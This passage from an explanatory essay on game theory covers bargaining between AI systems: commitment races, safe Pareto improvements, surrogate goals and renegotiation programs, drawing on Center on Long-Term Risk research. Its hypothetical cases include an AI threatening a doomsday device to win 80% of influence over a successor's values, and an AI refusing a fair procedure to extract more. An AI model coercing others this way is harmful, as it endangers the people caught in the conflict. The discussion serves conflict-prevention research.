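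He still expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. So his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how far one can rely on this.

### Committing blind on purpose

A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that bargainers don't need to rush to commit. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided that it doesn't look at the other side's commitment first. Both sides know this, so each should avoid looking and choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

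If each side commits to taking 49% of a pie, there is no conflict. If each commits to 51%, a rule for punishing the other side limits the loss. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then half a percentage point more for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If x is the share each ends up with, then

x = 49 − ½(51 − x),

which gives x = 47. The dispute costs them 6% of the pie. The second part of the punishment matters because, without it, a side could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a pushover and still keep 49% if it was wrong.

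Under this rule, the bargainers lose little only when their demands total not much more than 100%. If both commit to 60%, the same calculation leaves each with 20%, and if both commit to two thirds, each gets nothing. The post relies on superintelligent agents being good at guessing each other's demands.

Its author soon had doubts, and on 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might happen to imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, the author described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that bound itself before realising that the agent would make this exception. Yielding to such opponents saves the agent from a fight and can't encourage them, since they didn't foresee it. But if agents add this exception, an opponent that binds itself without thinking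 about them wins after all. The author now claims only that the rule can keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's

The programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate by making their own move depend on the other program, and bargainers could try the same thing. DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in 60% before either finds out. Each could instead commit to 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an opponent who foresees this exception can exploit it by locking in a high demand, so each may prefer to commit without the exception.

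*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each use a program to choose a meeting time. They meet only if both programs pick the same slot.

| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

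Bob might submit a program that picks slot 2 unless Alice's program always picks slot 1, in which case his picks slot 1 too. If Alice thinks this is likely enough, her best choice is a program that always picks slot 1. But Bob may expect a similarly flexible program from Alice and submit one that always picks slot 2. They then never meet, although both could have made their choice depend on the other's code. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible as well as cooperative ones.

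### Making failure less costly

Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make failed bargains less harmful. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the players bargain that leaves nobody worse off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a trusted representative decide whether to invade or only defend its existing borders. If both invade, they fight a devastating war. A country could also send its leader to claim the desert without an army, but an armed neighbour would then overrun it, so neither representative would normally consider this.

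The two parliaments can do better by giving new instructions. Each tells its representative not to raise an army and to choose only between sending the leader and staying at home. It also tells the representative to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a choice with exactly the same structure as before, so they should make the corresponding moves. The payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia are:

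| What each side would have done | Payoffs | What happens instead | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invade | −3, −3 | Both leaders claim the desert | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland invades | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland's leader claims it | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia invades | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia's leader claims it | 0, 2 |
| Neither invades | 1, 1 | Neither leader claims it | 1, 1 |

The first row improves and the others stay the same. Nobody has to know how likely a war was or agree on who should get the desert. If each representative would have invaded with probability 1/4, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

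The guarantee assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other parliament giving the same one, because an unarmed country facing an army gets −5. Finally, the representatives must act as if a harmless clash were a disaster. If they acted on the true payoffs, claiming the desert would always be better than staying at home, so both would claim it, and a country that would have got it unopposed would have to share it.

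A *surrogate goal* works in a similar way for one player alone. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. The player builds an agent that cares about something new and otherwise worthless, so that others will threaten that instead. In the virus case, the investor could build an agent that hates the sight of people burning their own money and responds to a threat to burn $149 million just as it would to the virus. The researcher would prefer this threat because a refusal would cost her $1 million less, and the market wouldn't crash if she carried it out. The agent has to be exactly as willing to pay as before, because the researcher would go back to the virus if it were less willing and could exploit it if it were more willing.

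### Renegotiating after the demands clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to players who submit their own programs and have definite beliefs about what the other will submit. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both defaults played each other.
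3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, each plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, each plays its default.

If Alice's default always picks slot 1 and Bob's always picks slot 2, both programs can propose slot 3, and each player gets 1 instead of nothing without weakening its original demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if players are sure nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each expects to do at least as well with some program of this kind as without one. This is because a player gains if the proposals match and otherwise gets the same outcome as it would have without renegotiation.

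But slots 1 and 2 are also improvements on not meeting, so the players could disagree about which to propose. To get around this, each program can list all the outcomes it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, players have no reason to leave out the outcomes needed to guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Players can safely offer this minimum because it gives an opponent no more than the opponent would have got by conceding completely, so nobody gains by holding out for it.

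The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the scheduling example, the guaranteed minimum is 1 for each player, compared with 0 for not meeting. In Chicken, it is 2, which is what a driver gets by swerving alone, compared with 1 for a crash. When Alice and Bob can divide $10 any way they like, the lowest efficient payoff is zero, so the guarantee helps them only if a failed bargain would lead to something worse than getting nothing, such as a fight. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players may get no more than the minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

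The agenda gives a starker example of how little a safe improvement may guarantee. One AI system demands half the influence over a successor's values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. DiGiovanni supposes that both keep their demands but agree to fight without the device if the demands clash, so they still fight, but something is left for the winner.

### Why a player might refuse an improvement

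An arrangement that would leave everybody better off can still fail if one player thinks it will lead the other to demand more. DiGiovanni raises this objection to Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal for settling a disagreement about fairness on terms that are worse for both sides. Suppose an AI system with strange values expects a well-meaning opponent to back down to avoid a costly fight. The system may refuse to join Yudkowsky's procedure, because an opponent who knew that the worst outcome had been ruled out would demand more.

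The natural remedy is to promise that one's demands won't depend on whether the other side takes part, which the agenda calls *participation independence*. This may not be strong enough, because a player could demand 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but only because it expected from the start that the opponent would. If it had known the opponent wouldn't, it would have demanded 50%. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers want to rule this out too, by requiring a player to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its opponent wouldn't take part. Nobody has settled which requirement is necessary.

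Either promise is hard to verify, because it concerns what a player would have done in circumstances that didn't arise. The results on renegotiation avoid this problem by assuming that players submit their programs without first seeing each other's, and can then read them exactly. DiGiovanni also acknowledges a flaw in the published method for guaranteeing the minimum. The method offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates in the right format, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Offering the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder appears to fix this, but he hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

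In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that are easier to check because anyone watching the game can see whether a player has broken them. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to use certain options. Another is a promise to play a harmless substitute game and then carry out the result the players have assigned to its outcome.

Timing also matters for these remedies, since a surrogate goal may work only if a player adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent with nothing left to lose from a threat may decide how much to demand. Well-meant restrictions can also prevent an agent from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt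 a surrogate goal, even one that would make its next conflict harmless.
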